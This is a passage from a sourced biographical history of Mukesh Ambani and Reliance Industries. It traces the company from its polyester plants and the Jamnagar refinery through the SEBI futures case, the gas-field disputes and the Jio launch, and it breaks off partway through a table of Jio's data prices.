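# Mukesh Ambani's career: from chemical engineering to chairman of Reliance Industries

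## Engineering degree, Stanford and the first polyester plants, 1957 to 1991

Mukesh Ambani (born 1957) is chairman and managing director of Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with businesses in oil refining, petrochemicals, retail and, through its subsidiary Jio, telecoms. In the year to March 2026, Reliance made a net profit of Rs 95,754 crore on revenue of about Rs 11.76 lakh crore, according to ANI's *Reliance FY26 Record Revenue, EBITDA, Profit* (2026). A jump in its share price in early November 2026 made Ambani the richest person in Asia, according to Business Today's *Mukesh Ambani overtakes ByteDance founder to become Asia’s richest person* (2026).

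Indian accounts use the units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). A lakh crore is a trillion, so Reliance's revenue of Rs 11.76 lakh crore for the year was Rs 11.76 trillion.

### The yarn trade and the licensing system

Reliance grew out of a trading business that Ambani's father, Dhirubhai, started in Bombay in the late 1950s after several years of work in Aden, now part of Yemen. Mukesh Ambani has given two figures for the money his father brought home. He told Nandy (1998), in *Infectious impatience is Papa's hallmark. We all want to inculcate it*, that it was Rs 50,000, which was worth over $10,000 at the exchange rate of the 1950s. In *Mukesh Ambani’s bold ambitions*, a much later interview for the consultancy McKinsey, he told Kumra that it was $100, about a hundredth as much.

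Dhirubhai traded spices first and then yarn. India made very little synthetic fibre at the time, and the government gave exporters of synthetic cloth the right to import some of this fibre. Using company filings and official reports, the economist Surajit Mazumdar concludes in *From ‘Outsider’ to Insider* (2016) that Reliance exported mainly to get these import rights, and that its real interest was the home market for scarce fibre. In 1966 the family moved into manufacturing, and by the early 1970s it had a successful cloth brand, Vimal.

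In 1977 the Ambanis sold shares in the company to the public. In its timeline, *Our History*, Reliance Industries credits the sale with starting an "equity cult" in India and records that investors applied for seven times the shares on offer. Mazumdar found that the sale originated with state-owned lenders, which had agreed to put up nearly 69% of the money for a Rs 12.5 crore expansion on the condition that the company go public. The family sold 28.2 lakh of its own shares, so the company itself received nothing, but it learned how many people would buy. During the 1980s Reliance raised about Rs 1,834 crore in 13 public issues, close to a tenth of all the money that private Indian companies raised this way.

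Mukesh Ambani has said that his father turned to small investors because banks were hard to convince in those years. The balance sheets don't fit that account very well, since loans made up about two-thirds of the group's liabilities in 1976–77. Public-sector banks and a state-backed development lender had supplied most of those loans.

All of this took place under what Indians called the "licence raj". Laws of 1951 and 1956 let the government determine where an industry went, how much it produced and at what price, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Entrepreneurship in Asia*. A company that wanted to build a factory needed an industrial licence, which specified a yearly tonnage. It needed another licence to import the machinery, plus approval for any foreign technology and for any sale of shares. Groups with assets above Rs 20 crore, a line Reliance crossed in 1975–76, also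 needed clearance under a monopolies law. Whenever the government refused a rival a licence, it protected the companies that already held one, which made their licences more valuable.

### UDCT and Stanford

Ambani's family expected him to study textiles, but he chose chemical engineering. In *Always invest in businesses of the future and in talent* (Dalal and Basu, 2007), he said he chose it because people thought it was the future, and joked that the line about plastics in the film *The Graduate* had influenced him. He entered the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Bombay, but left after a few weeks and joined his friends at the University Department of Chemical Technology (UDCT), now the Institute of Chemical Technology. In 2007 he made the move sound like an accidental result of exam timetables. In a 2025 speech at the institute, printed in DeshGujarat's *Mukesh Ambani Announces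 Rs. 151 crores to ICT on unconditional basis* (2025), he called it a deliberate choice of UDCT over IIT.

Ambani credits his teacher there, M. M. Sharma, whose first lecture was about how to make money in the chemical business. Sharma taught what Ambani calls the "economics of chemistry". He said "co-product" instead of "by-product" because he thought a plant should waste nothing and sell everything. By Ambani's account, Sharma went on advising Reliance for years without a fee and also lobbied the petroleum secretary in Delhi to open the chemical industry to private companies. Classes ended at 2.30 p.m., and Ambani then worked almost full time at his father's office.

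CNN's *Mukesh Ambani Fast Facts* dates Ambani's engineering degree to 1979. He went straight on to the MBA course at Stanford. William Sharpe, who later won a Nobel prize for his work in financial economics, made the strongest impression on him there. Sharpe opened by asking the class how to make a difference to the world.

Ambani says he left Stanford and went home because his father would not delay work on Reliance's polyester plant. The government had cleared the company to make polyester while he was there. He planned to finish the course in six months, spend a year in the World Bank's programme for young professionals, and then return to work on the plant. His father called the plan sensible but said he was starting work anyway, and refused when Ambani asked him to wait a year and a half.

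### When he left, and when he joined

CNN puts his departure in 1980, but Kumra puts it in 1981, as Ambani himself did in 2007. Government papers can narrow this down. On 8 August 1980 the commerce minister told Parliament that Reliance had applied to make 10,000 tonnes of polyester yarn a year and had not received a licence (Parliament of India, *Written Answers*, 1980). The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who check government spending, dates the first formal approval, a letter of intent, to 4 December 1980 and the full licence to 17 August 1981 (*Alleged Unauthorised Importations of Plant and Machinery*, 1989).

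A student who began a two-year MBA in autumn 1979 would have had six months left in December 1980. That fits Ambani's story and the letter of intent, but not the full licence, because his class would have graduated by August 1981. His father probably called him home around the turn of the year, though the exact month is uncertain. That would make both dates roughly right and his time at Stanford somewhat longer than the single year usually given.

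The two dates given for when Ambani joined Reliance can both be correct, because a board seat is different from a job. Reliance Industries' official profile, *Mukesh Ambani*, lists him as a board member since 1977, when he was about 20 and still an undergraduate. RIIL, another company in the group, gives 1981 as the year he joined in its own profile, also titled *Mukesh Ambani*. Ambani himself separates his student years in the office from the point when he "joined Reliance formally" and his father gave him a boss, Rasikbhai Meswani.

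By his own account, Ambani does not have an MBA. Both company profiles use the phrase "pursued an MBA", which is true of someone who never finished but is easy to misread as meaning he earned the degree.

### From cloth back to crude oil

He came home to work on the first stage of what Reliance calls backward integration, in which a manufacturer begins to make its own inputs. For a company that sells polyester cloth, the nearest input is yarn. A weaver that spins its own yarn keeps the yarn maker's profit and stops depending on import permits. But Reliance's group companies used only about 2,400 tonnes of yarn in 1976–77, so it would have to sell most of a 10,000-tonne plant's output to other weavers.

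The next step back in the supply chain is making the two chemicals that react to form polyester, purified terephthalic acid (PTA) and monoethylene glycol. This protects the yarn plant from shortages and a supplier's prices. But the chemical plants are profitable only at large scale, so the owner is betting that yarn sales will hold up for years.

PTA in turn comes from paraxylene, and glycol comes from ethylene. Producers get ethylene from a cracker, a plant that heats naphtha (a light oil product) or natural gas until the molecules break apart. A cracker gives its owner cheap ethylene but unavoidably produces propylene and other gases too, so Sharma's lesson about co-products applies to the whole factory complex, and it makes sense to use those gases to make plastics as well.

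Refineries make naphtha, which is also the starting point for paraxylene. Owning a refinery secures the supply, but naphtha is only a small part of what a refinery makes, so a polyester company that owns one also becomes a seller of diesel and petrol. The last link in the supply chain is crude oil. A producer with its own fields has some protection when oil prices rise, but it can also lose a lot of money drilling dry holes.

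Each step generally costs more than the one before, and a slump in polyester hurts every plant in the chain at once. But Mazumdar points out that the minimum efficient scale rises at each stage, so fewer competitors could follow. He also found that integration did little to free Reliance from imports, because each new plant replaced one imported input with another. Imports made up about 57% of the raw materials the company consumed between 1977 and 1990.

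Mazumdar argues that Reliance used textiles as a base from which to become a petrochemical producer, and rejects the story that it was integrating backward from cloth. Reliance added almost no weaving or spinning capacity after 1979, and by 1990 cloth brought in less than a fifth of sales. Some of Ambani's own remarks support this view, such as his comment that when he chose his degree in the 1970s, nobody had anticipated that Reliance was heading into chemicals. The plan to expand from cloth back to oil wells probably took shape later than company histories suggest. It is also not clear that Ambani "initiated" the journey, as his official profile says, because his father's yarn application was before the government while Ambani was still at Stanford.

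### Patalganga and Hazira

Reliance built the yarn plant at Patalganga, in the state of Maharashtra. According to a 2006 *Newsweek* profile by the journalists Moreau and Mazumdar, the plant could produce 10,000 tons a year when Indian demand was only 6,000, and it was finished in 18 months under the younger Ambani. That timing is correct if counted from 30 March 1981, when Reliance signed a technology agreement with the American chemical company DuPont, to the plant's opening in October 1982.

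The plant's estimated cost in 1980 was around Rs 40 crore, more than Reliance's entire net worth that year of about Rs 32 crore. Ambani told Dalal and Basu (2007), in *Mukesh Ambani on how Reliance was built*, that competitors were paying half a million to a million dollars for technology, while Reliance agreed to pay DuPont $5 million. He also said that the industry's experts kept temperatures and pressures in private notebooks, which they took with them when they left. Reliance wrote the settings down as standard procedures and put 25-year-olds to work beside DuPont's people. Ambani was recalling this 25 years later, but his account is specific, and the output figures suggest that the plant ran well.

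Customs officers later found that Patalganga had produced about 16,000 tonnes in 1983, its first full year, and about 20,000 in 1984. The demand figure of 6,000 was probably too low, and demand probably also grew very quickly once there was yarn to buy. The price of synthetics fell relative to cotton during the decade, and small powerloom workshops brought polyester to ordinary buyers. Policy also helped, because the government sharply raised the import duty on polyester yarn soon after Reliance began making it.

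Reliance then expanded almost every year. By 1985 it had licensed capacity for 25,125 tonnes of filament yarn and had added 45,000 tonnes of staple fibre, the short-cut form of polyester that mills blend with cotton. It added 100,000 tonnes of PTA and 60,000 tonnes of a detergent ingredient in 1987–88, and paraxylene in 1989.

Meswani died on 30 August 1985, and Ambani's father, Dhirubhai, had a stroke in February 1986. Ambani said that "from three of us running the business", he was suddenly alone. Dhirubhai had largely recovered by the summer, but Moreau and Mazumdar date Ambani's standing as a near-equal partner from that illness. The company did not stumble, and Ambani's explanation is that the polyester business already had a plan and a staff who knew it. He especially credits managers from state-owned companies, above all K. K. Malhotra, who arrived in 1985 and whom he calls his guru.

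In 1991 Reliance commissioned a second complex at Hazira, on the coast of Gujarat. Reliance describes the complex as the foundation of its rise to one of the world's largest integrated polyester producers. By then it was India's third-largest private business house, after the Tata and Birla groups. Its production chain was still incomplete, because it had permission to make ethylene but had not begun the project as of 1990, and its refinery at Jamnagar was years away.

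### Licences, politics and a book

Many people in Indian business attribute this growth to influence in Delhi. Nusli Wadia, whose company Bombay Dyeing competed with Reliance in polyester, said that officials had manipulated every polyester policy of the 1980s, and that his imported machinery rotted in the docks because he could not get a licence for it. Firstpost's *Nusli Wadia explains his loss to Ambani in polyester war* reports both claims, but they are weak evidence on their own because Wadia was the losing rival.

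Mazumdar's evidence is harder to dismiss because it comes from the approvals themselves. Before Reliance had started production at Patalganga, the Thapar group applied to build a larger yarn plant, and the government took two years to refuse. A year later it approved a big expansion for Reliance in the same month that the company applied. It also turned down other groups that wanted to combine yarn with its chemical inputs, as Reliance was doing. None of this proves a bribe or an improper order. Reliance's first licence looks ordinary, since a similar company, Orkay, received permission for a yarn plant on the same day. The pattern of favour appears later, when Reliance outgrew firms like Orkay.

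The most concrete accusation concerned the Patalganga plant, which was licensed to make 10,000 tonnes a year until November 1984 but had been making far more. Inspectors who visited in December 1986 counted 12 spinning machines where the import licences covered eight, and estimated the true capacity at over 55,000 tonnes. In February 1987 the customs department demanded that Reliance show why it should not pay Rs 119.64 crore in evaded duty. The case was difficult partly because a machine spins more tonnes of thick yarn than of thin, and Reliance had declared its capacity in tonnes without stating the thickness. In January 1989 the customs collector in Bombay held that the department had not established its charges and dropped them. The Public Accounts Committee was unconvinced and asked the government to review the order, which led to an appeal. The tribunal had still not decided the appeal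 when the committee returned to the matter in *Alleged Unauthorised Importations of Plant and Machinery* (1994).

When Dalal and Basu told Ambani that outsiders thought Reliance had succeeded by "managing the system", he did not deny that it had people who were good at getting licences. He said it had other people who were good at running plants, and that critics underestimated them. "Getting a licence is nothing; you have to build a sustainable business", he said elsewhere in the interview. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Reliance was only a lobbying operation, but it doesn't explain why the Thapars had to wait two years for a refusal.

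The fullest hostile account of the period is *The Polyester Prince* (1998), a biography of Dhirubhai by the Australian journalist Hamish McDonald. *Polyester Prince Revisited*, on paranjoy.in, recounts the book's allegation that the government changed import rules for polyester raw materials to help Reliance against its competitors. Reliance obtained temporary injunctions against the Indian edition, arguing that the book would defame it, and the publisher pulped the pages it had already printed. Because the injunctions came before publication, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Street sellers in Mumbai and Delhi still offered pirated photocopies. McDonald published a revised version in India in 2010, without some of the most contentious passages. The *Indian Express* had already run a series of investigations into Reliance's political ties in the mid-to-late 1980s, as Outlook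 India's *At The Hollow Observatory* recalls. Much of the record of how the company planned and ran its plants still comes from Reliance's own publications and Ambani's interviews.

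## The Jamnagar refinery, the chairmanship and the split with Anil Ambani, 1991 to 2010

In 1991 the Indian government began to dismantle the licensing system under which Reliance had grown. Import tariffs fell from 150% to 30% and later to 10%, and many people doubted that Indian manufacturers would survive. Reliance responded by expanding greatly. Ambani told Dalal and Basu that it had built about 75,000 tonnes of polyester capacity in the ten years of licences, and was producing 1 million tonnes by the middle of 1995. It had also assembled more than 300 people to run construction projects. The next project was an oil refinery, which would take the company's backward integration one stage back from petrochemicals.

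### Building Jamnagar

Reliance chose an arid site near Jamnagar, on the Gulf of Kutch in Gujarat, and in 1996 started work on a grassroots refinery, meaning one built where nothing stood before. Moreau and Mazumdar write that Ambani lived on the site in a shipping container, managed a workforce of 80,000, and flew back to Mumbai in a small plane to consult his father and answer critics who asked what Reliance knew about refining. He and his engineers compared 2,400 possible configurations for the refinery.

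The Jamnagar refinery could process 660,000 barrels of crude a day. Reliance Industries says it built the refinery in 36 months and opened it in 2000, while NS Energy's *Reliance Industries Jamnagar Refinery, India* gives 1999 as the opening year. The first units started up in mid-1999 and the rest followed by 2000, so the 36-month figure is about right.

Reliance also built a port, a power station and petrochemical plants on the site. The port let Reliance bring in crude on very large tankers, which are cheaper per barrel, and ship fuel directly to foreign buyers. The power station mattered because a sudden loss of electricity forces a refinery to shut down, and restarting can take days. The petrochemical plants took the refinery's propylene and paraxylene, which Reliance needed for plastics and polyester.

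Ambani was mostly a project manager. Nandan Nilekani, who then ran the software company Infosys, told Moreau and Mazumdar that Ambani's genius lay in assembling the people, skills and capital for a large project and then finishing it. Other people did the technical work. Bechtel, an American engineering company, was a main contractor. Hital Meswani, whose father had been Ambani's first boss, ran the refining business, and P. M. S. Prasad ran the search for oil and gas.

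### Where the profit came from

A refinery's gross margin is the value of everything it makes from a barrel of crude, minus the price of the crude. Heavy crude is cheap because when simple refineries distil it, about half comes out as a thick residue that sells as fuel oil, often for less than the crude cost. Jamnagar has a coker, which heats the residue until it cracks into lighter liquids and leaves behind a coal-like solid called petroleum coke.

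Suppose heavy crude costs $64 a barrel, petrol and diesel sell for $80, and fuel oil sells for $60 (round numbers for illustration). A simple refinery might turn 45% of the barrel into petrol and diesel and 50% into fuel oil, and burn the remaining 5% to run itself. Its products are worth $36 plus $30, or $66, so its margin is $2 a barrel. A refinery with a coker might get 85% petrol and diesel, plus 10% coke worth the equivalent of $20 a barrel. Its products are worth $68 plus $2, or $70, so its margin is $6 a barrel.

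Wages, maintenance and interest come out of that margin, and they are higher for the more complicated refinery. Still, an extra $4 a barrel at 660,000 barrels a day comes to about $960 million a year. The investment does badly if heavy crude stops being cheap, because the expensive equipment then earns very little.

Moreau and Mazumdar report that Jamnagar could make fuel for $2 or $3 a barrel less than its closest Asian rival, in Singapore. That would be worth roughly $480 million to $720 million a year at full capacity. They give no source for the figure, which probably came from Reliance, but the refinery's equipment makes a large advantage believable. Reliance Industries' *Refining & Marketing* gives the complex a score of 21.1 on an industry index that weights each processing unit by its cost relative to basic distillation. A refinery that could only distil would score 1.

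In S&P Global's *Reliance banks on Jamnagar refinery's flexibility to weather crude shocks* (2026), a Reliance executive said that Jamnagar had processed more than 240 grades of crude, and that this flexibility had helped it find other supplies when traffic through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed that year.

India became a net exporter of refined fuels, but it still imported most of its crude and spent much more on it than it earned from selling fuel abroad. Moreau and Mazumdar therefore go too far when they write that Jamnagar made India a net energy exporter.

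### Infocomm, the succession and the split

By the late 1990s Reliance's older businesses were producing more cash than Ambani wanted to reinvest in them. He recalled that his father let him decide what to do with it, and he chose telecoms. Reliance had already bid for mobile licences, but Ambani thought that phone calls alone would not stay profitable. He wanted a network that also carried information, which is where the name Reliance Infocomm came from. He hired some outside experts and filled the other positions with people who had built Reliance's plants.

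Ambani inaugurated Infocomm in December 2002, and it began selling service in 2003. It soon became India's third-largest telecom company. Like his father, Ambani wanted to cut the price of a call to about a US cent a minute. Rival operators complained that Infocomm was selling full mobile service on a cheaper licence meant for local wireless phones. The government ended the dispute in November 2003 by letting such companies convert their licences for a fee and a penalty.

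Dhirubhai died on 6 July 2002, before the launch, and left no known will. Mukesh became chairman and managing director later that month, and his brother Anil, who is two years younger, became vice-chairman. The appointments settled who ran Reliance but not who owned the family's controlling stake, which was held through many private investment companies. In November 2004 Mukesh acknowledged in a television interview that the family had ownership issues to resolve. Newspapers then covered the brothers' quarrel for months. Anil openly criticised how the board ran the company, and some people wondered whether Reliance would survive.

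Their mother, Kokilaben, announced a settlement in June 2005, and the companies completed the separation in January 2006. Mukesh kept Reliance Industries, with its refining, petrochemicals, and oil and gas exploration. Anil received Reliance Infocomm, the electricity company Reliance Energy and the finance company Reliance Capital.

Mukesh had by far the larger share. In 2006 the companies under his control had annual revenue of more than $22 billion, about 90% of it from Reliance Industries. But he lost the business he had chosen and built himself. He called the outcome "win-win" and said it was the first family split to increase the value of a business. Reliance's shares rose 15% in the first half of 2006, partly because of high oil prices.

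The brothers also agreed not to compete, which kept Mukesh out of telecoms, power and finance, and Anil out of oil and petrochemicals. In 2006 Mukesh entered retail, which the agreement left open to him, with plans for a national chain of shops that would buy directly from farmers.

### The export refinery

Reliance created a new company, Reliance Petroleum, for its next refinery, beside the existing one at Jamnagar. The new company sold shares to the public at Rs 60 each in mid-2006. Reliance kept 75%, the American oil company Chevron took 5%, and public investors held the other 20%.

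The refinery, which opened in 2008, stood in a special economic zone, where exporters paid no income tax on export profits for the first five years. According to Bechtel's *Jamnagar Oil Refinery*, most of the petrol and diesel was for the United States and Europe. Bechtel coordinated about 2,800 engineers and other professionals in 19 offices around the world, and the site employed more than 70,000 workers at its peak. Ambani had told Moreau and Mazumdar that this refinery would take 60% of the 36 months the first had taken, or about 22 months, partly because Reliance was training 20,000 people in a new welding technique. Bechtel says it took "less than three years", so he probably missed that target, but this was still very fast for a $6 billion refinery.

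The newer refinery's stated capacity was 580,000 barrels a day, which brought Jamnagar's total to 1.24 million. Reliance Industries now gives the total as 1.4 million, probably because the newer refinery can process much more than its original rating. Indian government tables list it at 35.2 million tonnes of crude a year, against 33 million for the older one. Reliance equates 33 million tonnes a year with 660,000 barrels a day, and at that rate 35.2 million tonnes is about 704,000 barrels a day. The combined capacity is then about 1.36 million barrels a day, which rounds to 1.4 million.

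### The Reliance Petroleum trades

In March 2007 the Reliance board approved a plan to raise money for new projects. It left the method to the chief financial officer and the controller of accounts, who decided to sell 22.5 crore shares in Reliance Petroleum, or 5% of that company. The share price was about Rs 150 at the end of September and reached Rs 295 on 1 November.

Reliance sold futures, which are contracts to trade at a fixed price on a later date, before it sold shares. Anyone who sells futures without first buying them has a short position and makes money if the price falls. This can be an ordinary precaution for an owner who is about to sell shares, because a gain on the futures makes up for a lower price on the shares.

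The problem was the size of the position and how Reliance built it. The rules limited each client to futures on about 1.01 crore shares. *In the case of Reliance Petroleum Ltd* (2017), an order by India's stock market regulator, SEBI, describes how Reliance signed agreements with 12 companies to sell futures on its behalf and pass on every profit or loss. Most held positions close to the limit. Together they were short 9.92 crore shares, nearly ten times what one client could hold. A single employee of a Reliance subsidiary placed all the orders.

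The futures expired on 29 November and settled at the average share price over the last half hour of trading. In the last ten minutes Reliance sold 2.25 crore shares. Its sales made up about 56% of the National Stock Exchange volume in that time, and it offered shares below the last traded price even when buyers were bidding more. Its agents were still short futures on 7.97 crore shares, so each rupee off the settlement price earned Reliance almost Rs 8 crore. The futures made Rs 513 crore in all, and SEBI called the whole operation a fraud.

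Reliance did not dispute the trades, but said they were a hedge. Its best argument, given in SEBI's later penalty order, *In the matter of Reliance Petroleum Limited*, was that manipulation would have lost it money. Pushing the price down by Rs 32 would have earned it about Rs 320 crore on the futures but lost it Rs 720 crore on the 22.5 crore shares it wanted to sell. This reasonably answers the claim that Reliance planned the entire month as a fraud. The argument is much weaker for the last ten minutes, because Reliance had already sold 18.04 crore shares by 23 November, and a lower price could no longer reduce its proceeds from those.

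The case took almost two decades, and produced separate rulings on the money and on the penalties:

| SEBI's order | Securities Appellate Tribunal | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017: Reliance to repay Rs 447.27 crore plus 12% interest | November 2020: upheld, 2 to 1 | 29 May 2026: set aside, along with the finding of fraud |
| January 2021: Rs 25 crore penalty on Reliance | December 2023: upheld | 29 May 2026: upheld |
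| January 2021: Rs 15 crore penalty on Ambani | December 2023: quashed | 11 November 2024: SEBI's appeal dismissed |

SEBI had held Ambani responsible because he was in charge of the company's day-to-day affairs. The tribunal disagreed. It relied on the minutes of two board meetings and found that the two executives had carried out the trades without his knowledge, according to Rediff's *SC Dismisses Sebi Appeal in RPL Stock Case* (2024). It also held that the law in 2007 made managers answerable for a company's criminal offences, but not for breaches that carried only a civil penalty, as Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court grants relief to Reliance; sets aside fraud finding* explains. The Supreme Court told SEBI, "You can't chase a person like this for years," and saw no legal question worth hearing in its appeal.

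The tribunal also cleared two companies that SEBI had accused of financing the 12 agents. Both belonged to a project to build a new city outside Mumbai. Anand Jain, a school friend of Ambani's, promoted the project.

The Supreme Court held that the tribunal had made an "egregious error" on the fraud finding against Reliance itself, according to *Supreme Court Grants Relief To Reliance Industries* (Mittal, 2026). The court cleared the company of fraud and ordered the return of Rs 250 crore that it had deposited during the appeal, but agreed that Reliance had broken the rules on position limits.

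Some accounts confuse this case with another that the court decided on the same day in 2024. Business Today's *SC junks SEBI's pleas against two SAT orders against Mukesh Ambani, others* (2024) distinguishes the two. The other case concerned shares that the Ambani family and connected companies acquired in 2000 by converting warrants from 1994. SEBI imposed a penalty of Rs 25 crore, saying that they should have made an offer to public shareholders. The tribunal overturned the penalty, and the Supreme Court also dismissed SEBI's appeal in that case.

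### The Krishna-Godavari gas field

Reliance's search for its own oil and gas had its biggest success in 2002, when it found gas under deep water in the Krishna-Godavari basin, off India's east coast. Reliance held 90% of the block, known as KG-D6, and the Canadian company Niko held the rest. Under their production-sharing contract with the government, signed in April 2000, the companies pay for exploration and drilling, recover those costs from sales, and split what remains with the state. BP bought part of Reliance's share in 2011.

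Production began in 2009. Reliance's company history says this was "just over two years" after the discovery, but the dates it gives are seven years apart. Two years is closer to the time since December 2006, when the government approved the final development plan.

Under that plan, output was to reach 80 million cubic metres of gas a day. It peaked below 70 million in 2010, then fell steeply as water and sand got into the wells, and by the end of 2013 it was less than a fifth of the planned rate. Reliance blamed the geology. The government said that Reliance had drilled too few wells, and disallowed more than $2 billion of the costs that the company wanted to recover. Reliance took the dispute to arbitration.

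Another dispute is over who owned the gas. Gas flows towards lower pressure, so a producing well can draw it from under a neighbour's land or seabed. The state-owned Oil and Natural Gas Corporation (ONGC) held the next block, where it did not start production until January 2024, according to Zee Business' *Setback for Mukesh Ambani*. In 2013 ONGC alleged that Reliance was selling ONGC's gas. The consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton confirmed in 2015 that the reservoirs were connected, and the government then demanded about $1.55 billion.

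Reliance won the arbitration in 2018. Most of the arbitrators held that the contract did not forbid Reliance to extract gas that had migrated into its block, though one thought it needed specific government approval to keep the revenue. A Delhi High Court judge upheld the award, but two judges of the same court overturned it on 14 February 2025. Business Standard's *SC refers Reliance KG Basin gas dispute to mediation, names ex-judge Desai* (2026) gives their reasons, the most damaging of which is that Reliance had failed to disclose a 2003 report about the connection between the reservoirs. If that is right, Reliance had reason to expect the problem six years before it produced any gas.

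The judges also classed the arbitration as domestic because the lead claimant was Indian. Indian courts can set aside a domestic award for an obvious legal error, but not an international one.

Business Standard describes an award of Rs 14,750 crore, and Roy's *Supreme Court refers Reliance KG Basin case to mediation* describes one of Rs 12,800 crore. Both figures appear to be the $1.55 billion demand converted at different exchange rates. The arbitrators decided that Reliance did not have to pay that sum; they did not award it the money. The government's current claim, made after its 2025 victory, is $2.81 billion, according to Informist's *SC accepts RIL plea to resolve KG-D6 gas migration case through conciliation* (2026).

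Reliance and its partners appealed to the Supreme Court, which sent the dispute to mediation under a retired judge, Ranjana Prakash Desai, on 30 October 2026. *Supreme Court postpones KG basin gas dispute hearing to Dec11* (Malik, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the court on 4 December that the two sides had held five sessions and that talks were at an advanced stage. The court will hear the case again on 11 December, and the High Court's ruling against Reliance stands for now.

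The brothers fought again over the price of the gas. Under the 2005 settlement, Anil's group was to get 28 million cubic metres a day for 17 years, mainly for a power station he planned near Delhi, at $2.34 per million British thermal units. In 2007 the government approved a price of $4.20, and Reliance refused to sell for less. The difference was worth roughly $670 million a year.

Anil's company sued and won in the Bombay High Court in 2009. On 7 May 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for Reliance. It held that the gas belonged to the state until it reached the buyer, that the government could therefore set its price, and that a private family agreement did not bind a company with millions of other shareholders.

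Sixteen days later the brothers cancelled their agreement not to compete and replaced it with a narrower one, which only kept Mukesh from building gas-fired power stations to sell electricity. He was now free to go back into telecoms.

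## Jio: the return to telecoms, the 2016 launch and the 2026 share listing

On 11 June 2010, 19 days after the brothers cancelled their non-compete agreement, Reliance agreed to buy 95% of the internet provider Infotel Broadband. Infotel had just won spectrum, the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies, in a government auction. It was the only bidder to win in all 22 of India's telecom zones, known as circles. The Hindu's *Reliance Industries to acquire Infotel Broadband* puts the cost of the spectrum at Rs 12,872 crore, while Business Standard's *RIL to buy Infotel for $1 bn* gives a government figure of Rs 12,848 crore. Reliance paid Rs 4,800 crore for new Infotel shares, so the money went to the company rather than to its previous owners.

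Reliance had not bid in the auction, but it announced the deal within hours of the result, so it had probably agreed on terms beforehand. The analyst Alok Shende told Knowledge at Wharton that the plan had been in preparation long before the brothers made peace.

### Six years of building

Ambani told shareholders that Reliance could now offer fourth-generation (4G) wireless service across India, as Governance Now's *RIL looks at offering 4G services; to collaborate with telcos* (2010) reports. Outsiders doubted that 4G alone would be enough. Shende thought Reliance would certainly buy an operator with an older network for phone calls. K. Raman, a consultant at Tata Strategic Management Group, could not think of any company in the world that had built its whole business on the newest technology.

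Reliance expected to spend about $5 billion in all. Nine years later, a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *India's Reliance Jio does U-turn on call charges* (2019), put the cost of launching Jio at some $40 billion. That is too high for the years before the launch. In the 2016 speech on Reliance Industries' *Chairman & Managing Director* page, Ambani said the whole company had invested over Rs 2.5 lakh crore (roughly $37 billion) in five years. Much of that went into refining and petrochemicals. The Reuters figure is more believable as a total up to 2019.

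Infotel's licence covered only internet service, so it could not use its spectrum for ordinary phone calls. Phone companies that won spectrum in the same auction could, because each winner's use of the spectrum depended on its existing licence. In 2013 the telecoms department let Infotel, which Reliance had renamed Reliance Jio Infocomm, move to a licence that included voice calls. Jio paid a fee of Rs 1,658 crore for the change, based on 2001 prices.

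*Report No. 20 of 2015*, by India's national auditor, the CAG, concludes that the old price gave Jio an undue advantage of Rs 3,367.29 crore, which implies a fair fee of about Rs 5,025 crore. Jio denied receiving any favour, according to Business Standard's *Reliance Jio got advantage of Rs 3,367 crore*. The exact sum is debatable because it depends on how much a 2001 price should have risen in 12 years. The change of rules is harder to defend, because other internet companies might have bid more in 2010 if they had known they could add voice later.

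The auditor also described the roll-out of wireless broadband as negligible four years after the auction. Infotel's spectrum was in a high band, around 2,300 MHz, which can carry a lot of data but does not travel far or get through walls easily. In March 2015 the company bought more spectrum in 13 circles, in the 800 and 1,800 MHz bands (Reliance Jio, 2015). Lower frequencies reach further, so covering the countryside takes fewer towers.

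### How a data network carries calls

An older phone network reserves a channel for each call and keeps it open until someone hangs up, even while both people are silent. A 4G network cuts all its traffic into small packets and sends them over shared capacity. It carries phone calls as data too, a method called voice over LTE, or VoLTE. Jio built only a 4G network. Its rivals used 4G for data but passed calls to their older networks, so they had to keep two or three networks running.

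A call needs very little of that capacity. As a rough illustration, a call that uses 40 kilobits a second in each direction takes about 0.6 megabytes a minute. At Rs 50 a gigabyte, the average price Jio announced at its launch, that much data costs 3 paise (Rs 0.03). Jio put the usual price of a call at 65 paise a minute. Someone who talked for ten hours a month would use about 0.36 gigabytes, so once Jio had built a network for video, free calls cost it very little.

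Calls to other networks cost Jio more, because an operator had to pay the receiving network a termination charge of 14 paise a minute, several times the value of the data in the example. Jio's customers also made far more calls to other networks than they received from them. According to estimates in the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *The Telecommunication Interconnection Usage Charges (Thirteenth Amendment) Regulations, 2017* (2017), 4G customers in Andhra Pradesh in late 2016 made about ten minutes of calls to other networks for every minute they received. Jio was then the only operator carrying voice over 4G. Its network design made free calls between its own customers cheap to provide, but Reliance had to subsidise calls to other networks until the regulator lowered the charge.

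The design also excluded anyone with an older phone. Reliance therefore sold its own 4G smartphones, starting at Rs 2,999, and a Rs 1,999 pocket router that connected 2G and 3G devices.

### The launch

Ambani presented Jio at Reliance's annual general meeting on 1 September 2016. The transcript on Reliance's website is wrongly dated 24 June. The company's press release, Reliance Jio (2016), gives the September date, and News Nation (2016) reported the speech live that day. The transcript is also machine-generated and garbles some numbers, but the slides and the live report confirm the main prices.

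Ambani promised that domestic calls to any network would be free for good, with no roaming charges, saying "Jio will never charge for voice". Data would cost about Rs 50 a gigabyte, against Rs 250 for the data packs then on sale. Everything would be free from 5 September to 31 December. He set a target of 100 million customers "in the shortest possible time". The Hindu reported that the deadline for this was December 2016, but the transcript contains no such date.

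None of the ten main plans on Jio's price list offered ordinary 4G data as cheaply as the Rs 50 figure suggested. The average price fell below Rs 50 only if a customer also used the full allowance at Jio's Wi-Fi hotspots, or downloaded a lot between 2 and 5 a.m., when most plans had no limit.

| Plan price (Rs) | 4G data (GB) | Rs per GB, 4G only | Wi-Fi data (GB) | Rs per GB, 4G and Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
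| 149 | 0.3 | 497 | none | 497 |
| 499 | 4 | 125 | 8 | 42 |
| 999 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 33 |
| 4,999 | 75 | 67 | 150 | 22 |

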